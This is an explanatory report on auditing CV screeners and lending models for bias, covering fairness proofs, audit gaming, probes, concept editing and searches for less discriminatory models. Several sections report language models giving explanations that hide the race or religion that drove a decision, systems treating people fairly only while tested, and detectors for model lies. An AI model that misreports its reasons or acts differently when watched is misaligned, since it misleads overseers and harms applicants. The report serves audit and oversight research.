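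A rejected applicant could find such a certificate useful because it concerns their own case, but it is weak evidence about groups. A screener that never uses an applicant's sex can still pass 50% of men and 40% of women if their test scores differ, and everyone not exactly at the pass mark would have a positive radius. A small radius may only mean that the applicant was close to the pass mark, since the radius shrinks there even if the model ignores protected characteristics.

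*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the gap between groups. Its proof uses the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, such as how far apart the two groups' averages are on each feature and how far anyone is from their own group's average. Because the proof never runs the model on individual cases, it can handle much larger models than earlier fairness proofs. FAIRZK proved a bound for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

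The reasoning is easiest to follow for a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. The squeezing function never rises more steeply than ¼, so a difference in totals can produce at most a quarter of that difference in scores. If wᵢ is the weight on feature i, dᵢ the difference between the groups' averages, and rᵢ the furthest anyone is from their own group's average, a simple bound of this type is

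gap in average scores ≤ ¼ × ( |Σ wᵢdᵢ| + 2 Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ )

If a model uses two features with weights 0.4 and 0.2, the group averages differ by 0.5 and 0.2, and nobody is more than 1 away from their group's average, then the bound is ¼ × (0.24 + 1.20) = 0.36. Only 0.06 of this comes from the difference between the groups. The other 0.30 allows for the worst possible spread of people within each group. FairZK uses more refined bounds, and for networks with several layers it also has to prove a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input.

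Zhang and colleagues report that their bounds correlate closely with the models' actual fairness. Correlation is enough to rank models, but a vendor that promises a gap of at most 0.05 needs a bound of at most 0.05, so a loose bound can leave a fair model without a certificate.

FairZK bounds the gap between the groups' average scores, which can be very different from the gap in pass rates when a screener uses a threshold. If everyone in the first group scored 0.61 and everyone in the second scored 0.59, the averages would differ by 0.02. With a threshold of 0.60, the screener would pass the whole first group and reject the whole second group.

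### Trained under a fairness constraint

The third kind of statement is about how the developer made the model. The main example is Confidential-PROFITT, which Shamsabadi and colleagues built for decision trees, models that sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The developer trains the tree with an algorithm that limits unfairness, with adjustable strictness, as the tree grows. The developer then commits to the tree and its training data, and proves that the paths the training records take through the tree satisfy the fairness limits. The proof covers intermediate branches as well as final decisions, and supports both demographic parity and equalised odds.

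This is the closest of the three to a design claim, because it ties the model to a step the developer took to reduce bias. But it establishes fairness only on data the developer chose, and Confidential-PROFITT assumes the developer commits to its real training data. Proving what that data contains is a separate problem.

### From a certificate to the answers people get

None of these certificates helps an applicant if the vendor certifies one model and uses another. One remedy is to prove that each answer came from the certified model, but Franzese and colleagues report that FairProof takes about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters. Their own system, OATH, postpones most of the proof computation.

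OATH begins with an ordinary certificate, for which the vendor commits to its model and proves that the model is fair on a calibration dataset. When the vendor then answers clients' queries, the auditor receives commitments to each query and its answer, so the vendor can't alter either afterwards. Later, the auditor picks a random sample of these answers, and the vendor proves that each one came from the certified model and that the model was fair on the clients' queries too.

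Checking a sample is enough because the vendor learns which answers it must prove only after it has given them. As with check queries, the chance of detection depends on the share of answers affected. If the vendor had used another model for 2.5% of its answers, 120 random checks would detect the substitution 95% of the time, whether it had answered ten thousand queries or a million. Zhang and colleagues report that OATH needs about 7,600 proofs for a million queries. By the same arithmetic, that many checks would have a 95% chance of detecting substitution in as few as 0.04% of answers.

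OATH delayed clients by 0.23 seconds per query, and Franzese and colleagues put the later audit at 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters. But Zhang and colleagues, whose system competes with OATH, estimated that OATH would take 343,000 seconds, or about four days, to prove the fairness of a network with only 62,000 parameters.

OATH is the only one of these systems that covers both a result claim and an identity claim on real cases. It assumes that the vendor, the clients and the auditor don't collude, which is easier to believe of a bank's customers than of a hiring tool's clients, who are employers rather than applicants. An employer that likes the tool or fears a lawsuit might help the vendor by adding invented applications that narrow the gap between groups. OATH also needs each query to include the person's group, which many employers don't send to a vendor.

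### A 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds

Language models are far larger than the networks described so far. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports that generating a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The auditor can check such a proof in less than half a second.

They achieved this partly by leaving out training. Other systems that prove each training step are much slower. According to their comparison, one called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove a single step for a network with 10 million parameters. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a formula to apply to the model's output, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The developer then proves that the formula gives a particular value when the committed model is run on those texts.

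The proof establishes only that value. It doesn't show how the developer trained the model, how the model treats other texts, or whether customers get the same model. The proof also uses a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, which may not behave exactly like the deployed version.

Liang and colleagues arrived at the figure of 131 seconds by timing the model's main operations separately, on artificial numbers with the dimensions of a 13-billion-parameter model, and adding up the times. They estimated some of these times from those for other sizes. They did not run the whole proof on a real model of this size or carry out a fairness audit. The figure is for a text of 512 tokens, about a page, and excludes the commitment to the weights. At their rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, the commitment takes about half an hour, but the developer has to make it only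 once for each version of the model.

At 131 seconds per one-page CV, 10,000 CVs would take about 15 days on one GPU, or less than four hours on 100, if processing them together saves no time. That would be a lot of computation for a routine test but feasible for an annual audit of a widely used product.

The fairness check that Liang and colleagues propose would need changing for this purpose. It compares the model's loss, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to a text, on texts about two groups. A model could have equal losses on CVs from men and women and still pass different shares of them, so an auditor of the screener would need a formula that counts passes.

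| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-SR117 | Gap on given records | Four-feature logistic regression | 4 seconds for each of 32 proofs |
| FairProof | Radius for one person | About 130 parameters | 1 to 4 minutes per person |
| FairZK | Upper limit on the gap in average scores | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| OATH | Gap on clients' queries, with the certified model | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds per query, plus 9.7 in the audit |
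| zkLLMPoT | Value of an agreed formula on given texts | 13 billion parameters, from separate timings | 131 seconds per 512 tokens, plus the commitment |

The largest models in the table have the least direct evidence about who passes and who doesn't. A proof of the gap in real decisions comes closest to telling applicants what they want to know, but it remains practical mainly for small models.

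### Valid proofs of misleading results

In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that a valid proof can support a false conclusion. Soundness guarantees a statement about one particular dataset, but auditors usually want to know how the model will treat people it is applied to later. Drawing conclusions about them from the proof requires assumptions that many systems don't enforce.

One assumption is that the vendor commits to a model before it sees the test data. Otherwise, it can prepare a model that behaves well on those cases and differently on others. Many published designs either don't say when the vendor first sees the data or suggest using public datasets, which any vendor can study in advance. The other assumption is that when the vendor supplies the data itself, as in Confidential-PROFITT, it supplies the real data.

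Luck and colleagues tested how much this matters using decision trees trained on standard research datasets. Some of their models had a gap close to 0 on the audit data but close to 1, the maximum, on new cases from the same population. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the problem. The effect on neural networks was smaller in their preliminary experiments, which measured accuracy instead of fairness. One set of networks was 89% accurate on the audit data and 70% on new data.

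Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published systems and judged six at least partly vulnerable, including Confidential-PROFITT. FairProof is not vulnerable because it has no test set, and OATH can rely on clients' real queries even if the vendor chose the calibration data badly. The review did not include FairZK, zkAudit, ZK-SR117 or zkLLMPoT. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the older systems is not broken. The problem is that the property these systems were designed to prove is not the one an auditor needs to check.

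Their repair is mostly a matter of order. The vendor commits to its model, the auditor then draws new cases at random from the relevant population, and only after that does the vendor build its proof. zkLLMPoT follows the same order. The vendor can no longer fit the model to the test, so the remaining uncertainty is ordinary sampling error, which Luck and colleagues calculate for demographic parity. If the true gap is more than 2δ above the highest measured gap that the auditor accepts, the chance of a pass is at most

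4 × e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the size of the smaller group in the sample and δ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses.

With 5,000 people per group, a 0.1% chance of error requires a δ of about 0.029. To guarantee a true gap of at most 0.12, the auditor would have to reject any measured gap above 0.12 − 0.058 = 0.062. The CV screener's measured gap is 0.10, so it would fail. The vendor can prove that the gap is at most 0.12 among those 10,000 applicants, but not, at this level of certainty, among applicants in general. The formula is cautious. The usual calculation of sampling error gives an allowance about half as large, but the screener would still fail.

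Auditors can normally use a test set only once, because the vendor sees it while building the proof. They therefore need new test cases for each audit, further cryptography to keep the cases hidden, or continuous checks on real queries.

The test also needs a fairly drawn sample. In the design by Uddin and colleagues, a bank first commits to its whole pool of mortgage records, ideally when it files them with regulators anyway. A public source of random numbers then determines which records enter the test. The examiner must fix the date of the draw in advance, because an examiner trying to help a bank could otherwise wait for a favourable one. Uddin and colleagues have not yet built this part. Their experiment used a fixed, published value in place of the random numbers and sampled from a file they already held.

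### Data, labels and measures

With the repaired design, a vendor whose true gap is well over the limit passes about once in a thousand audits, so a pass could multiply the odds that its claim is true by up to 1,000. But if the vendor controls the pool of applications, and 5% of biased vendors could secretly clean it up before the audit, the maximum falls to 20, the same as with a substituted model. A better proof cannot raise that maximum, because the proof takes its data as given.

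Data can be bad without anyone being dishonest. While testing their system, Uddin and colleagues found that one of the 32 proofs kept failing because a single mortgage record had an absurd loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code entered in place of a real figure. They limited extreme values by a published rule and retrained the model, and the gap on the held-out applications fell from 0.0911 to 0.0653. They attribute the first model's distortion to that one record. If the failing proof had finished, the system could have certified a gap close to 0.0911, and the proof would have been valid.

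Group labels come from outside the proof as well. Suppose the two groups are the same size and a share e of the labels in each is wrong, for reasons unrelated to the decisions. Then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the screener's gap of 0.10 appears as 0.05 and meets the stricter limit. A commitment to the labels would stop anyone from changing them later, but it wouldn't correct them. Checking whether they are right requires another source, such as applicants' own statements.

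The choice of measure matters even more here than in an ordinary test, because an auditor who holds only a zero-knowledge proof cannot see the screener's 10,000 decisions and so cannot calculate other measures later. If the vendor proved only that the screener satisfies equalised odds, the auditor would need those decisions to calculate the demographic parity gap. The auditor must therefore ask for every measure before the vendor builds the proof.

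## Whether evidence of low bias requires looking inside the model

An auditor with *black-box access* can only send cases to a system and read its answers. An auditor with *white-box access* can also read and change the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer. Vendors usually resist white-box access because it could expose their trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call that claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

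### The case for outputs alone

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws now require proof of things that behavioural tests can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test record as a model that never had one. But for a bound on demographic bias, they rate behavioural evidence "sufficient" and evidence from the model's internals "not needed".

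The case for this exception has three premises:

1. A claim that the gap is at most 0.05 is a claim about decisions.
2. An auditor can observe decisions, and can sample enough of them to make the margin of error as small as necessary.
3. The system makes decisions in the audit the same way it makes them for customers.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of a CV screener because it makes thousands of similar decisions. A hidden objective, by contrast, might affect behaviour only in a rare situation that no tester thinks to create.

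The third premise is the weak one. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, say that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice, but the guarantee fails if a vendor alters the system's answers during an audit. The argument about hidden objectives then applies to bias too, because a biased screener that treats people equally only during tests produces the same results as a fair one. Seth and Sankarapu describe behavioural evidence about demographic bias as "often adequate", which leaves some room for such cases.

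### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The gap between two groups' pass rates is a difference between averages, so random sampling supplies the assumption needed to estimate it. But their point still holds for rare failures. Suppose the CV screener rejects everyone who mentions a particular women's college, and one applicant in 5,000 does. A random sample of 10,000 applications would include about two of these people, and the effect on the gap would be less than 0.001. The vendor's claim about the gap could therefore be true even though the screener rejects all of these applicants.

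White-box access makes such failures easier to find. An auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would move the score, and use them to search for inputs that cause these failures. This works less directly on text than on images, because a word can't change by a small amount.

Casper and colleagues also point out that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a black-box auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. If a vendor adds a filter that evens out a biased model's pass rates across groups, the combined system may pass every test. If an employer then switches the filter off, the bias will return, and an auditor who tested only the combined system would have had no warning.

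### What extra access was worth in experiments

Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks as auditors to measure how much access to a model helps an audit. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the target model it could see.

In the first task, the auditor had to estimate a model's demographic parity gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding large gaps in some and penalising them in others. The auditor saw the answers to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. They measured success by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one.

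The second task was to detect manipulation in another 1,500 classifiers. A dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different case. The researchers chose that case so that the decision flipped but the model's confidence stayed about the same. They scored the auditors by AUROC, the chance that an auditor rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

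In the third task, the auditor had to tell whether a language model was lying about simple facts. The four models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, had 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap (error) | 0.01 to 0.03 lower | 0.04 to 0.10 lower | 0.02 to 0.10 lower |
| Detecting manipulation (AUROC) | 0.19 higher | Higher, up to about 100 queries per model | Little |
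| Detecting lies (AUROC) | 0.13 higher from one internal layer | 0.17 higher without internal layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 higher |

The figure for data in the first row applies to auditing networks with at least 10,000 parameters.

Access helped least with the gap because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor already has. That reason applies to a model of any size, but the error figures are harder to generalize. Each classifier took five numbers as input and had only 865 parameters. The auditors had also trained on 1,155 similar classifiers with known gaps, and nobody auditing a commercial screener would have such a set. An audit of 100 queries is also very small. If an auditor compares the pass rates of 5,000 people from each group, the average error is already about 0.008, so access to the internals could not reduce it by as much as 0.01.

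With manipulation, an auditor who saw only the decisions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, seeing the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06, and seeing the first by 0.05. The benefit of this extra access depended on how careful the manipulation was. When the researchers stopped matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

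This method finds answers that don't belong to their questions. It wouldn't catch a vendor that ran a separate, fairer model for the whole audit, because every answer would come with genuine activations from that model. Detecting such a vendor requires evidence that the audited model is the deployed one, such as attestation.

The results for lies give reason for caution about internal evidence in general. With 3,000 examples and full access, the auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the auditors for two of the models fell to about 0.5, and for some models more access made the results worse. An internal detector that works on one sort of hiring decision may likewise fail on another. Goyal and colleagues did not test for bias in language models, so their results don't show how much access would help there.

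### Finding a group inside a model

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts something about the input, such as an applicant's gender. An auditor runs the model on CVs from people of known gender, trains the probe on some of the activations and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts gender well, the model represents gender in some form.

A probe that fails can also be informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of sample conversations.

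For bias, this idea gives an exact bound. Take two groups of equal size, with pass rates p₁ and p₂, and guess that everyone who passed belongs to the first group and everyone rejected belongs to the second. The guess is right for a share

½ × p₁ + ½ × (1 − p₂) = ½ + ½ × gap

of the applicants. The model calculates its decisions from its activations, so the best possible probe must do at least this well. Therefore

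gap ≤ 2 × (accuracy of the best possible probe − ½)

The CV screener has a gap of 0.10, so anyone could guess applicants' groups with 55% accuracy from its decisions alone. To prove using probes that the gap is at most 0.05, an auditor would have to show that no probe can guess applicants' groups with more than 52.5% accuracy.

An auditor can rarely prove that gender can't be predicted from a model's internal representations, because they can only try some probes, and a more complex one might succeed where those failed. Models that process CVs also tend to represent gender whether or not they use it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which representations of people's professional biographies encoded gender. If a probe predicts gender correctly 95% of the time, the upper bound on the gap between men's and women's selection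 rates is 0.90, which is too high to be useful even if the model is perfectly fair.

### Removing a group from a model

An *intervention* tests whether a representation matters by changing it and measuring what happens to the decisions. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender. Their method, affine concept editing, works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on inputs about two groups and average the activations for each.
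2. Take the difference between the averages, adjust it for how much each activation normally varies, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two averages along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processes a new CV, replace each activation vector v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The edit sets every CV's position along u to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Suppose a model stored only two numbers for each CV, with averages of (3, 5) for men and (1, 5) for women. Then u points along the first number, and the midpoint is 2. A man's CV at (3.4, 7) and a woman's at (0.6, 7) would both become (2, 7), so the rest of the model would process them identically.

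Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open-weight models, using 111 real CVs from IT workers. As with the commercial models, instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the hiring task became realistic. Adding details about Meta raised the race gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. The edit always brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and typically below 1.

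The edit also worked on cues that were not used to build it. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using artificial scenarios, then tested the edit on CVs that had no names but mentioned the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit reduced that advantage. A college can also signal prestige, but an edit based only on race would be unlikely to remove an effect of prestige.

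The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three of the models and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. An auditor who tried only the cruder edit might have wrongly concluded that these models depended on race, when the edit had broken them.

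This is good evidence that the directions affected decisions. Making the edit required access to the model's internals, but interview rates were enough to show that it reduced bias, and an auditor can measure those without such access.

### Later hiring studies

Several studies in 2026 tested related behaviour in other settings, but none repeated the internal edit. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* gave five models 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with men's names, and telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all the advantage.

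Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused Karvonen and Marks's CVs with seven models. Most of the race and gender effects they reported were between 3 and 5 percentage points, again in favour of Black and female candidates.

Other results don't fit this pattern. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When the wording was the same, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

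The direction of bias can also reverse from one generation of models to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* across 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each model.

These differences support using the internal edit, which moves both groups to the same midpoint whichever group the model favours. They are also a reason to repeat the outside test for each model and each kind of output, since an edit that equalises interview rates may leave a difference in salary estimates.

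### A screener that represents gender and one that uses postcodes

Two imaginary screeners show how a probe can mislead. The first is a language model that writes a short summary of each applicant before making a decision. It represents gender because it must choose between "he" and "she" in the summary, but gender has no effect on who passes, and men and women pass at the same rate.

The second never receives names, gender or ethnicity. It passes 60% of applicants from some postcodes and 30% from the others, whatever their ethnic group. But 80% of the first ethnic group live in the favoured postcodes, compared with 20% of the second. The pass rates are therefore

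first group: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

second group: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

and the gap is 0.18.

| Check | Screener that represents gender | Screener that uses postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for gender or ethnicity | Right 95% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
| Change the applicant's name | No decisions change | No decisions change |
| Remove the representation | No decisions change | Gap falls from 0.18 to 0 |
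| Compare pass rates | Gap of 0 | Gap of 0.18 |

The probe gives the fair screener the worse score because it detects information in a model whether or not that information affects the decision. The postcode screener has no separate representation of ethnicity, and the probe is right 80% of the time only because ethnicity can be predicted from the postcode.

A paired test that changes only the name can't detect the postcode screener's bias, because the screener doesn't take names as input. A tester could change the postcode instead, but would first have to suspect that it mattered. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* notes earlier findings that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their inputs exclude protected characteristics.

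Comparing pass rates on real applicants gives the right answer for both screeners, even if the auditor doesn't know which stand-in the system uses. This is the strongest argument for Seth and Sankarapu's exception. But the comparison doesn't explain the gap. If the two groups also had different test scores, the auditor would need an intervention, or a paired test on postcodes, to find out how much of the 0.18 gap came from where people live.

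Interventions can also mislead, because a direction that separates two groups may carry other information. If women in the training examples had more part-time experience, removing the "gender" direction could also remove some information about hours worked, and the decisions might change even if the model had never used gender. An auditor can check for this by removing unrelated directions of similar size and by testing whether the model still reports applicants' hours correctly.

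### What a model's own explanation is worth

Reading a language model's explanations of its decisions, instead of looking inside the model, can miss bias. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second model to search the stated reasoning of three models in settings where race or gender had affected their decisions, and found no mention of either characteristic. They then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of those cases.

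Arcuschin and colleagues used an automated method to look for influences on a model's decisions that the model does not mention. Another model suggests characteristics that might matter and rewrites each application with and without them. The method reports a characteristic if it changes decisions significantly but the target model mentions it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

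In one test, researchers added a sentence about religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its responses cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For two applications with identical finances, its responses described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

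Models sometimes mention these characteristics. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded many possible biases because the models cited them often enough, though a statement that something was "not a factor" also counted as citing it.

A model's explanation is another of its outputs, and it may not describe how the model reached its decision. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the risk of an inaccurate explanation is greatest in tasks like CV screening, where a plausible reason is easy to find after the decision. In a hard calculation, the model may need the steps it writes down. If biased models give job-related reasons as often as fair ones do, then reading such reasons shouldn't change an auditor's estimate of how likely the model is to be biased. An explanation that cites an applicant's race is much more informative, and an auditor should follow it up.

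Asking a model to reason can change its decisions even if the reasoning is a poor account of them. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, three commercial models had race gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned first, then returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. These findings came from comparing decisions. An auditor can test whether a fact caused a decision more reliably by changing the fact and running the case again than by asking the model.

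### How much access to ask for

If a vendor claims only that the gap in a named population is below a limit, a large random sample of decisions is enough, as long as the auditor can rule out altered answers and substituted models. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the auditor should then spend any extra money on testing more cases. A claim that a model "does not consider gender" needs more evidence. Paired tests can refute it, but they cover only the signals of gender that the tester thought to change, while an intervention inside the model can also affect signals that nobody listed. Internal access is also more valuable if customers will use the system in settings the auditor can't test.

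Auditors can use white-box methods without receiving a copy of the vendor's model. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on the vendor's servers but not download the weights. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface flexible, thorough and secure at once, since some combinations of results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work at the vendor's offices under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do.

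Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. A bias audit report should state whether the auditors saw only the model's decisions, also saw its scores, or could change its activations. This matters because "we found no sign that the model uses race" means little if the auditors could only change the names.

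## Evidence that the design reduced bias

A vendor can build a screener with a small gap by luck. Suppose it trains one model, never compares how different groups fare, and sells it. An independent tester may correctly measure a gap of 0.04, but nobody at the company tried to reduce it, and the next version may have a gap of 0.10. Another vendor may try everything reasonable and still have a gap of 0.10, because every other workable version is as bad or worse. A claim to have minimised bias is therefore a comparison with the versions the vendor could have chosen instead, and a test of the finished product gives no information about those versions.

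### Four candidate screeners

"Minimise" can't simply mean making the gap as small as possible, because a screener that passes everyone has no gap and no use. A more exact claim is that no available alternative has a materially smaller disparity at an acceptable cost in accuracy. Write a for a model's accuracy, g for its gap, and a_max for the accuracy of the most accurate model available. The vendor then claims that no available alternative satisfies both

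a(alternative) ≥ a_max − ε

g(alternative) ≤ g(chosen) − δ

where ε is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and δ is the smallest reduction in the gap that counts as material.

Suppose the vendor has four candidate screeners and sets ε at two percentage points and δ at 0.03. Screener A is the one from the earlier examples, whose decisions for 75% of applicants match the records of who would do well.

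| Screener | Accuracy | Gap | Does choosing it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0.10 | No, because C's gap is 0.06 smaller |
| B | 76% | 0.12 | No, because C's gap is 0.08 smaller |
| C | 74.5% | 0.04 | Yes, because D is too inaccurate to count |
| D | 69% | 0.01 | Yes, but it gives up seven points of accuracy |

The verdicts depend heavily on ε. If the vendor accepts a loss of only one point, C no longer counts as an alternative, and all four choices support the claim. Even choosing B supports it, although B has the largest gap, because A's gap is only 0.02 smaller. A vendor that sets ε after seeing the table can therefore justify whichever model it prefers.

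The word "available" weakens the claim further. If the vendor had never built C, it could truthfully say that none of its candidates was a better choice than A. The claim is useful only if the candidates include those a reasonable search would have found.

### Why equally accurate models can differ

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Screener A makes 2,500 mistakes among 10,000 applicants. The last column of this table shows the same number of mistakes distributed differently among the applicants.

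| Mistakes | Screener A | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| First group, suitable but rejected | 900 | 1,025 |
| First group, unsuitable but passed | 400 | 275 |
| Second group, suitable but rejected | 600 | 475 |
| Second group, unsuitable but passed | 600 | 725 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Pass rates | 50% and 40% | 45% and 45% |

The gap disappears and accuracy stays at 75%. But the rearranged screener does worse on equalised odds, since it passes 66% of suitable applicants in the first group and 76% in the second. A claim about design therefore needs a named measure, just as a claim about results does.

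Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate models *model multiplicity*. In American discrimination law, a policy that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity is a *less discriminatory alternative*, and an employer or lender can be liable for refusing to adopt one. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a company can hardly call a model with a disparity "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

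Equal pass rates conflict with accuracy only above 90% accuracy, far beyond what screener A achieves. A perfect screener would pass 3,000 people in the first group and 2,000 in the second, and closing that gap would take 1,000 wrong decisions, or 10% of the total. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version of this limit and judge that it rarely matters in practice. They add that arithmetic alone doesn't produce a usable model. The rearranged column shows that a better set of decisions exists, but it may be impossible for any model to make those decisions from applicants' CVs.

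### What searches find

The simplest search repeats the same training with different random choices, such as which records the model learns from. Laufer and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. For each method, they randomly sampled up to 100 models from a pool of 10,000, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and tested that model on another set. They measured utility as the share of suitable people a model selects minus the share of unsuitable people it selects.

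| Predicting who earns over $50,000 | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −0.045 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −0.017 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, new samples | −0.010 | +0.012 |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.006 | +0.013 |

The gains are real but mostly small, and only the random forests clearly improved on both measures. On the second dataset, a much smaller one of German credit applicants, the search produced no significant reduction. The model it picked had the smallest gap on new people only about 1% of the time, no better than choosing one of the 100 models at random.

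That failure shows the risk of small samples. Suppose 100 screeners all have a true gap of 0.10, and a vendor tests each on a separate sample of 5,000 people per group. The lowest measured gap will typically be about 0.075 by chance. The vendor therefore has to retest the screener it chooses on people who weren't in any of the earlier samples.

Retraining also explores only a narrow range of models. Black and colleagues recommend comparing disparities at every stage of development, including the choice of what to predict. For example, models that select tax returns for audit showed smaller disparities when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated, and this change required no new data. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different families of models as well as versions within one family. Without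 some search, a vendor is relying on luck. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a randomly chosen model may be much more discriminatory than the best of the equally accurate alternatives.

For the CV screener, a documented search would contain:

- the measure, the groups, ε and δ, all dated before the first run;
- every choice the vendor varied, such as whether to predict managers' ratings or how long people stayed in the job;
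- the accuracy and gap of every candidate on the same applicants, including those the vendor rejected;
- a final test of the chosen model on new applicants;
- the reason the vendor stopped searching.

Black and colleagues treat the last item as a basic requirement, along with a procedure for deciding when to adopt an alternative.

American lenders have done this work the longest. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, but the tests and searches varied widely between firms. Some lenders sort the variables a model might use into green, yellow and red lists, and ban the red ones. The interviews suggest that lenders do this work mainly because government examiners visit and ask to see it. That pressure may weaken, because the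 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed liability for unintentional disparities from its main lending regulation. However, courts have consistently read the underlying statute as imposing that liability.

### A search at a real lender

Upstart, an online lending platform, uses machine learning and data about borrowers' education to assess loan applications. After two advocacy groups raised concerns about discrimination, it agreed in December 2020 to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, and two technical partners examine its model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was below 0.90, the level at which the firm would look for alternatives.

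The monitor retrained the model with many combinations of its existing variables and adjusted its technical settings. It then had to decide how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Upstart measured the error in its predictions of default and early repayment on five subsets of its data and averaged the results. The monitor estimated that, if Upstart repeated this with other data, the average would fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it adopted the model, so it should also accept an alternative whose error was at most 10 points higher.

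| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

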